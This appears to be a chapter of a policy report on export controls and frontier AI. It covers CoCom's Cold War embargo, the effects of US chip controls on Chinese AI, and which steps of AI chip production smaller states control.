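### CoCom and Soviet computing

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) made the longest attempt to deny technology to a great power. The United States and its main European allies set it up in 1949, and it lasted until 1994. By then it had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. It had no founding treaty and met in Paris, for many years in secret.

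CoCom kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. Adding an item also required unanimity. In the early 1950s the United States wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, but its allies wanted to trade. In 1954 the allies secured a much shorter list, limited more closely to goods of military value. Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), describes this as a change from economic warfare to a narrower strategic embargo, which the allies could more easily sustain.

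Each government had to enforce the rules on its own companies, and some companies broke them. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Its export papers described a simpler model that needed no exception to the rules. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. An employee of the Japanese trading company that helped arrange the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985. The Japanese government accepted Toshiba Machine's denial until the United States produced more evidence.

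The four machines sold for about $17 million. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine about $16,000, while the US Congress banned the company's products for three years. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track, but the damage is disputed because the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. The case still embarrassed the entire export control system, although it involved only one dishonest exporter.

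Smugglers got American computers to the Soviet Union by buying them through front companies and sending them through countries outside CoCom. In 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an advanced American computer system that had come through South Africa. Soviet intelligence also collected designs. Governments can now do some of this remotely, and Yoo (2026) finds evidence that states may use cyberespionage to get round export controls.

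The Soviet lag in computing was large, but estimates of it vary. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of American computers, and its first copies appeared about seven years after the originals. In 1985 US intelligence put the Western lead in microelectronics at four to six years, down from ten to twelve in the mid-1970s, and attributed much of the Soviet gain to Western equipment the Soviet Union had acquired. The officials behind that estimate wanted stricter export controls, so they had a reason to emphasise these acquisitions.

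CoCom caused only part of the gap that these figures show. Seymour Goodman, an American specialist on Soviet computing, attributed much of the gap to the Soviet economy, which gave factories little reason to improve software or serve their customers. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) blames the decision to copy Western chips, because by the time a factory could reproduce one, Western companies had moved on to the next. CoCom probably made both problems worse by cutting Soviet engineers off from Western suppliers and equipment. It did not stop the Soviet Union from building thousands of nuclear missiles, which needed far less computing power than frontier AI does.

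The controls were costly for the countries that imposed them. A US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that they had cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone. CoCom's members accepted such losses partly because they feared the Soviet Union and relied on the United States to defend them. The members of a coalition of smaller states might share a fear of superintelligence, but they would have no powerful ally to hold the coalition together.

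### How frontier AI differs

Like a nuclear weapons programme, frontier AI needs inputs that few countries can make, and governments may see it as decisive for their security. AI is more exposed to sanctions in one respect, because a developer must keep buying better chips to stay at the frontier, while a state with enough bombs can stop buying centrifuges and still be a nuclear power. The United States has used this dependence against China since 2022 through its chip controls. Falling a few years behind also matters more in AI, because the industry moves fast, whereas a bomb of 1950s design is still a deterrent.

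Frontier AI also differs from these programmes because private companies build most of it and sell it. A government pays for a bomb out of taxes and earns nothing from it. AI developers have customers and investors who can finance workarounds on a scale that neither Pakistan nor the Soviet computer industry could match. But their sales also give a coalition something to threaten. Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civil nuclear power makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because the country has more to lose. Companies that sell cloud services and software in Europe and Japan are similarly vulnerable, and their shareholders might press for a compromise before their governments would.

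A coalition would be acting later than the United States did with South Korea, which had not yet built a reprocessing plant and could give up its programme by cancelling an order. American and Chinese developers already have trained models, large data centres and thousands of experienced researchers. An embargo could not take these back, just as Canada could not take back India's reactor. It could restrict only the chips and equipment that developers had yet to receive. Pressure on South Korea also had a legal basis in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the country had ratified in 1975. A coalition would lack such a basis because neither the United States nor China has promised to stop short of superintelligence.

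## What have chip controls done to China's AI?

After four years of American-led export controls, China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Yet its best models have stayed roughly seven or eight months behind the best American ones. The controls are the closest real test of the sanctions plan, because they deny a great power the chips, machines and memory that frontier AI needs. But a coalition of smaller states would have to impose its sanctions without American help.

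### The controls since 2019

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell one to China. In October 2022 the US government restricted Chinese purchases of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, so a year later the US government tightened its limits to cover those.

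The United States also needed to control equipment that other countries make. Its foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American officials used the rule to claim authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted similar controls. Japan restricted 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in 2023. In December 2024 the US government extended its controls to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

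In 2025 the United States and China began to bargain with their controls. The US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip again, and China agreed to license exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In September the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, and China answered with broad controls on rare earths. Each side then suspended its new measures for a year. In December the US government said it would also approve sales of Nvidia's H200. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China.

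For months the change had little effect. By May 2026 officials had licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but their records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Chinese government had reportedly urged some companies to pause H200 purchases and use domestic chips, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes. But Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200-family chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

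Until recently, US rules also generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned. The firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

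The rules in late 2026 are therefore strict on equipment, memory and the newest chips, but uncertain on older chips. Days after the new rule came out, the US Treasury secretary said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### China's share of compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

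Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower estimate, finding that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that their share had fallen over time. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which probably account for much of the difference.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's compute and 3% of the world's. The researchers used two methods. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted from lawful buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised that to about 530,000. They then estimated sales on China's black market from the number of dealers and the amount each one sells,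 which gave about 700,000.

The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this range. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent servers on to China.

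These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, so Chinese developers had more compute than the totals suggest. American controls caused only part of the shortage. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, apparently to build up its own industry.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the company will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

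Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Of its 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China and 750,000 use a slower type of memory. The other 510,000 use foreign HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

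But Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly. CXMT, the largest, made HBM from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a forecast of 100,000 a month in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about total Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be about 17 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

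SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes a growing share of the processors. Without EUV machines, it has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones and print each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses to make Nvidia's chips.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, but Huawei's designs suggest that yield is a problem. Huawei's best processor of 2025 combined two pieces of silicon, each about 665 square millimetres, and TSMC reportedly made many of these pieces. Its successor relies much more on SMIC and uses pieces of about 400 square millimetres. A smaller piece is less likely to contain a flaw, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei reduced the size to get more working chips.

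China has made some progress towards its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to be ready for production until after 2030, more than a decade after the Dutch government refused to let ASML sell one to China.

Chinese chips also have worse software than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It then went back to Nvidia hardware.

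### The gap between the best models

Researchers usually express China's lag in months by finding when an American model first did as well as a given Chinese model on the same tests. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), has also compared models, partly with unpublished tests that developers could not have prepared for. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag. *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) describes a comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested how well open-weight models carry out tasks useful for cyberattacks.

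| Models compared with the frontier | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, by DeepSeek's estimate (CFR) | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Leading open-weight models, cyber tasks (Clark) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks (Clark) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

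The gap looks much smaller in raw test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best models, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. Scores like these are hard to convert into a time lag, and they depend on which tests the researchers choose. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and the model did considerably worse on several of them.

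The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how it compares with American models depends heavily on the test. It beat the leading American models at designing web pages, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented as a sign that the gap had closed. The British and American institutes then had it attack a simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, on 41 known software flaws, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

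By November some observers thought China was slipping again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. Public comparisons may also understate the American lead, because American companies hold back some of their best models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening for that reason. Together, the estimates put the lag at four to nine months for most of the period, with no clear trend since the controls began.

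### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

Analysts name several causes of China's lag but rarely estimate how many months each accounts for. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers lacked compute both because of the controls and because they had less money, and that this applied especially to start-ups. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without controls, the Chinese companies would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals.

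In January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu named the chip controls as a constraint, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected that the officials were lobbying their own government to let them buy Nvidia chips. If so, they may have exaggerated how far behind they were, but their statements are still evidence that they wanted the chips.

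Copying keeps the gap between American and Chinese AI smaller than China's shortage of compute would suggest. A developer that sees a rival succeed knows which approach is worth trying, and can often reproduce the result with several times less compute. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. American developers have accused Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, but according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, this is only part of the explanation. Chinese developers have also found ways to train and run models more cheaply.

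A company that follows its rivals' methods would lag even with plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even if a company instantly understood a rival's new method, it would still need to train a model with it, which might take three months. Working out the method takes more time. If Chinese developers would have been followers anyway, at least three months of their seven-month average lag would exist without the controls, which could then account for at most about four months. The controls could account for more if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up and led, and for less if money limited them more than chips did.

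Chip controls have probably limited how widely China can use AI more than they have limited the quality of its best model. A company needs enormous numbers of chips to serve customers and run experiments, even with an older model. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology, told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers.

### Delay or self-sufficiency?

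Supporters of the chip controls argue that the controls have given the United States a lead in compute that China cannot close this decade. McGuire uses this argument to oppose selling the H200 to China. Epoch AI's forecasts support the argument, showing Huawei falling further behind Nvidia in computing power per chip even if Huawei meets its own targets.

Critics argue that the controls led China to develop technology it used to buy. CSIS acknowledges that China had long wanted to depend less on American technology, but thinks the controls united companies and officials who had not been fully committed to that goal. In 2025, for instance, the United States blocked sales of chip-design software to China for a few weeks. The Chinese government redirected money to domestic suppliers, and its sense of urgency continued after the ban ended. Friedlander (2026), in *The Limits of Great Power Economic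 Statecraft*, goes further, arguing that it was never realistic to expect export controls to hold back Chinese technology. She points to DeepSeek's success, loopholes through third countries, and the American decision to trade away some controls for rare earths.

A related criticism is that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. Joseph Hoefer, an adviser quoted in *The Open-Weight Advantage*, says the controls may be limiting compute but backfiring on the performance of Chinese models. This is hard to prove, because developers with plenty of chips also try to use them efficiently. Much of the Chinese work is also public, so American companies can use the same methods on more hardware.

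In 2025, China could produce very little computing power without foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's sales are a weaker sign of self-sufficiency, because they can grow when buyers have no alternative. The company expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

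Chinese developers also still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and some pay smugglers well above the normal price. They would have little reason to if domestic chips were an adequate replacement. So far, the evidence favours the view that the controls delayed China's progress, at least in compute. The critics are probably right about the longer term, because China is building a memory industry and an EUV programme that would have grown more slowly if it could have kept buying from abroad.

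The next two years should test the controls better. China's stockpile of foreign memory is running out, and the United States has restricted chip rentals. If the controls work as their supporters think, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027 and 2028. If the gap stays at about seven months while Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's, compute matters less to a follower than most people in the industry believe.

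### What carries over to a coalition

Controls on chip-making machines have held better than controls on chips. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, often inside ordinary servers. China is not known to have obtained a complete EUV machine, which is the size of a bus and needs regular service from ASML. This is encouraging for smaller states, because several of them make chip-making equipment, while American companies design most AI chips.

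Chinese companies expected the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and bought enough to make more than a million AI chips. Amadori's treaty would announce its penalties in advance, which would give American and Chinese companies an even clearer signal to stockpile. To prevent this, a coalition might have to restrict exports of a vital part before it made any demands.

A coalition would also have to keep changing its rules. The United States began with chips and equipment in 2022, closed a gap for weaker chips in 2023, added memory in 2024 and dealt with rented chips only in 2026. It could make these changes fairly quickly because one government made the decisions. CSIS found that the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use technology, takes three years on average to agree on a new or revised control.

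A coalition without the United States would lose most of the enforcement behind chip controls. American prosecutors can charge people who divert Nvidia chips, and the foreign direct product rule gives the US government authority over foreign factories that use American tools. ASML's machines contain American parts. Smaller states could pass similar laws, but they would have to apply them to American companies on American soil.

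China's experience is also weak evidence of how fast the United States would slow down. Chinese developers kept their lag short because they could copy a leader that had no chip restrictions. If a coalition cut off both countries, neither could make up for missing chips by copying a better-supplied rival. The same loss of compute could then delay the frontier by much more than the few months it has set China back. But the delay would start later, because the United States already has most of the world's AI chips and would keep them.

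The controls also have not tested whether a target would agree to stop, because the United States never offered to lift them if China gave up frontier AI. It tried to limit what China could build, and China responded by spending more on its own chips and using its rare earths to win concessions.

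## Which steps in making AI chips do smaller states control?

Smaller states do most of the physical work of making an AI chip. American companies design the best chips, write the design software and make many of the factory tools. But Taiwan fabricates and packages most of the processors, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that goes with them, Japan supplies materials that every advanced factory uses, and ASML in the Netherlands makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. The United States already makes some advanced processors domestically, but its planned HBM plants are not yet operating.

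### From design to data centre

An AI processor such as Nvidia's B200 starts as a design in California. Engineers lay out its 208 billion transistors with software from three companies that together hold about three quarters of the market. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but has its head office in Oregon, so a coalition would have little to withhold at this step.

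Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's wafers. ASML's *Strategic report* describes how a factory builds each layer of a chip. Machines deposit a film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist, and the factory bakes and develops it. Reactive gases etch away the unwanted material, and a beam of ions may change how the silicon conducts electricity. The factory then strips off the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

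Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead the markets for most deposition, etching and inspection machines. Smaller states dominate narrower steps. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it, and nearly all of those used with EUV lithography.

The photoresist is mostly Japanese too. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo dominate supply, and Japanese firms hold about 90% of the market for advanced types, according to industry estimates. Factories use photoresist every day and cannot store it for long because it spoils within months. They also tune their processes to a particular product, so even a good substitute needs long testing.

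A lithography machine gets its pattern from a mask. EUV masks are mirrors made of 40 to 50 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make most of the blank masks. A third, Lasertec, makes the only machines that inspect finished masks with EUV light. Inspection matters because any flaw in the mask would be copied onto chip after chip.

Taiwan's TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google. It earns about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and produces around 90% of the most advanced processors. Samsung and Intel have broadly comparable processes, but a designer that moves to either must redo much of the chip's layout and retest it, which usually takes more than a year.

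The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical wires. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sold about 80% of the world's HBM in 2025, and SK Hynix alone sold more than half. The American company Micron sold most of the rest, but it makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments control exports.

TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side on a finely wired base, then attaches the package to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the server. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film for advanced substrates. The last step, assembling the servers, is the easiest to move. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do most of it, in Taiwan, Mexico and increasingly Texas.

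The table gives rounded industry estimates of market share, mostly for 2025. The replacement times are rough judgements of how long a determined, well-funded government would need.

| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Nearest substitute | Time to replace | US or Chinese inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | About 60% | Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in US) | Not needed by US | Already American |
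| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | 100% | Chinese prototype; older machines | About a decade | US-made light sources; Chinese rare earths in magnets |
| Photoresist coating machines | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% | Screen (Japan), Semes (South Korea) | 3–5 years | Some US components |
| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (Japan) | About 90% | Qnity (US), Dongjin (South Korea) | 2–4 years | Some fluorine compounds from Chinese minerals |
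| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC (Japan) | Nearly all | S&S Tech (South Korea) | 3–5 years | US deposition machines |
| EUV mask inspection | Lasertec (Japan) | 100% of tools using EUV light | KLA (US), with other kinds of light or electron beams | 3–5 years | Little public information |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced | Intel (US), Samsung (South Korea) | 2–5 years | US factory machines and design software |
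| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% | Micron (US, but made in Taiwan and Japan) | 3–5 years | US factory machines |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most | Intel, Amkor (US), ASE (Taiwan) | 1–3 years | US factory machines |
| Substrate film | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 90% | Sekisui Chemical (Japan) | 2–3 years | Little public information |
| Server assembly | Foxconn (Taiwan) | About 40% of AI servers | Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan), Dell, Supermicro (US) | About a year | US chips; Chinese circuit boards and parts |

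### How EUV lithography works

A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the width of the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics gather and focus, and k₁ reflects how well the chipmaker has refined its process. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres with an NA of 1.35, so with a k₁ of 0.27 they can print features of about 39 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so it can print features of 13 nanometres even with a lower NA of 0.33 and a less demanding k₁ of 0.32. ASML's newest model raises the NA to 0.55 and can print features of about 8 nanometres. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print its finest layers in several passes.

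EUV light is hard to make. According to Trumpf, the German company that makes the laser used to produce it, a generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, where the laser hits them. It strikes each droplet twice, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. The tin becomes a plasma, a hot gas of charged particles, and gives off EUV light, which a curved mirror collects.

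Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so only about 2% is left after 11 reflections, including the one off the mask (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). The machine therefore needs an extremely powerful laser and nearly perfect mirrors. Trumpf's latest EUV laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*.

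### Why only ASML makes the machines

ASML spent decades developing EUV, while its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up. Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, produced the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. In the 1990s, American national laboratories and chip companies worked together to study the main technical obstacles. ASML gained access to that research and bought an American lithography company in 2001. Its 2006 prototype took 23 hours to expose one wafer, and its main production model now exposes 220 wafers an hour.

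A new competitor would also have to match ASML's suppliers, which provide about 80% of the materials and parts in its products. The German company Zeiss is ASML's only source of lenses and mirrors, and the two companies have an exclusive arrangement. ASML says that if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a prolonged period, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The German government therefore has nearly as much potential control over new EUV machines as the Dutch government.

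Replacing ASML would take years because a rival would have to rebuild engineering knowledge that exists mostly in people's heads, according to *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank. ORF Middle East suggests that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build a competing EUV machine together, but says this would require a decade-long investment programme. If they succeeded, the Netherlands would lose its monopoly, and a coalition would need another member's cooperation as well.

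### How many machines, and for whom?

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Each costs at least about $220 million. ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 of the main type in 2026 and planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It was considering another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110 a year.

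According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), ASML said in October 2026 that even its planned supply for those two years would fall short of demand, and some customers had already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. heise online's *Lithography systems* attributes the limit largely to Zeiss and Trumpf, which can expand only gradually. The shortage helps a coalition because it would keep American chipmakers from stockpiling EUV machines as Chinese companies stockpiled HBM.

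The main users of EUV machines are TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron. They need them to make both memory and processors, so withholding new machines would limit both. ASML does not sell EUV machines to China. In 2025 the United States received only 12% of ASML's machines of all kinds, compared with 25% for South Korea and 22% for Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. An embargo on shipments to the United States alone would therefore miss most of the EUV machines that produce chips for American companies. Taiwan and South Korea would also have to stop selling those chips to the United States, or the Netherlands would have to stop supplying machines to Taiwan and South Korea.

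### Engineers and spare parts

About 95% of the lithography machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. But they need maintenance, and EUV machines need more than older types. Tin from the plasma dirties and damages the collector mirror, which chipmakers may have to replace about once a year. The mirrors and much of the control software come only from ASML and its suppliers.

ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, and €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that paid for upgrades that made machines faster, not for repairs, so these figures overstate how much customers depend on ASML to keep production going. ASML acknowledges that customers may do more of the work themselves or hire someone else. Companies in China are reportedly upgrading older DUV machines through unofficial channels. That would be much harder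 with EUV machines, at least until someone else could make the optics.

The Dutch government would have more control over ASML's spare parts than over its engineers. ASML has an EUV support team in Chandler, Arizona, and a training academy in nearby Phoenix. If the Netherlands ordered ASML to stop servicing American factories, some of its engineers there might go to work for Intel or TSMC. They could keep a machine running until a part wore out that they could not make or repair.

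The United States can also stop ASML from making EUV machines. ASML builds their light sources in San Diego and has another factory in Wilton, Connecticut. ORF Middle East argues that American components and patents give the US government a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports. Either country could therefore stop new machines from reaching the other's preferred customers, and neither could quickly make them alone.

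### What the United States can already make

American plants have reduced TSMC's leverage more than that of the memory makers. The table's dates for future production are company plans as of early 2026.

| Plant | What it makes | Production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first factory | Processors on a 4-nanometre process, including for Nvidia | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second factory | Processors on a 3-nanometre process | Planned for 2027 |
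| Intel, Arizona | Intel's own processors on its most advanced process | Since 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Advanced processors, including AI chips for Tesla | Planned to start in 2026–27 |
| Micron, Idaho | Advanced memory chips | First wafers planned for 2027 |
| Micron, New York | Advanced memory chips | Planned for around 2030 |
| Intel, New Mexico | Advanced packaging | Since 2024 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Planned for 2028 |
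| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Planned for 2028 |

TSMC's first Arizona factory might supply more AI processors than its size suggests. TSMC originally planned for it to process 20,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 60 of the large pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200, which needs two. If 70% of the pieces worked and the factory made nothing else, it could supply about 5 million B200s a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips of all types in 2026.

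This estimate is generous because the factory also serves other customers, including Apple, and Nvidia's newer processors use a 3-nanometre process. But in an emergency, the US government could direct much of the factory's output to AI. In that case, Taiwan's refusal to sell processors would sharply reduce supply but not end it.

Packaging would limit American output more. In 2025 TSMC still sent wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor's plant is not scheduled to be ready before 2028. Intel's plant in New Mexico can already combine processors and memory in one package, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Intel's methods.

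The United States is weakest in HBM. Micron's first new factory in Idaho is due to produce wafers in 2027, but producing large volumes of tested HBM would take longer. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana will stack memory chips made in South Korea, so it would be of little use during an embargo. Until Micron's new factories reach full production, American AI chips will depend on memory from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan.

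TSMC, Intel and Samsung rely on Dutch lithography machines and mostly Japanese photoresist and mask blanks in their American plants, as they do elsewhere. American companies make some photoresist and could make more, but chipmakers would have to test it for each important layer of a chip. China, which makes less advanced AI processors without EUV lithography, also buys much of its best photoresist from Japan.

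### Who can refuse an export?

The Dutch government already decides whether ASML may export EUV machines and its more advanced DUV machines. In November 2025 the European Union made licences compulsory in all member states for exporting some chip-making equipment, including ASML's DUV immersion machines, to any country outside the EU. The Dutch government would therefore not need a new law to refuse an American order, but it would need to justify the refusal on grounds that EU export law recognises, such as security. A general EU embargo would be harder, since EU sanctions require all 27 governments to agree.

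Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. When it restricted chip-making equipment in 2023, it kept simpler licensing rules for friendly countries, including the United States, but it could withdraw them. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licences for three chip-making materials, including EUV photoresist. Samsung reportedly obtained some photoresist from a Belgian company partly owned by the Japanese firm JSR, and South Korea began investing in its own suppliers. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode suggests that Japan can act quickly but would also need to control its companies' foreign subsidiaries.

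South Korea's Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licenses for strategic goods. Most of the country's control list comes from the international supplier groups, so the government would probably have to add HBM. A separate law requires companies to get government approval before transferring important memory technology abroad. This could help stop SK Hynix or Samsung from moving production to the United States to escape an embargo.

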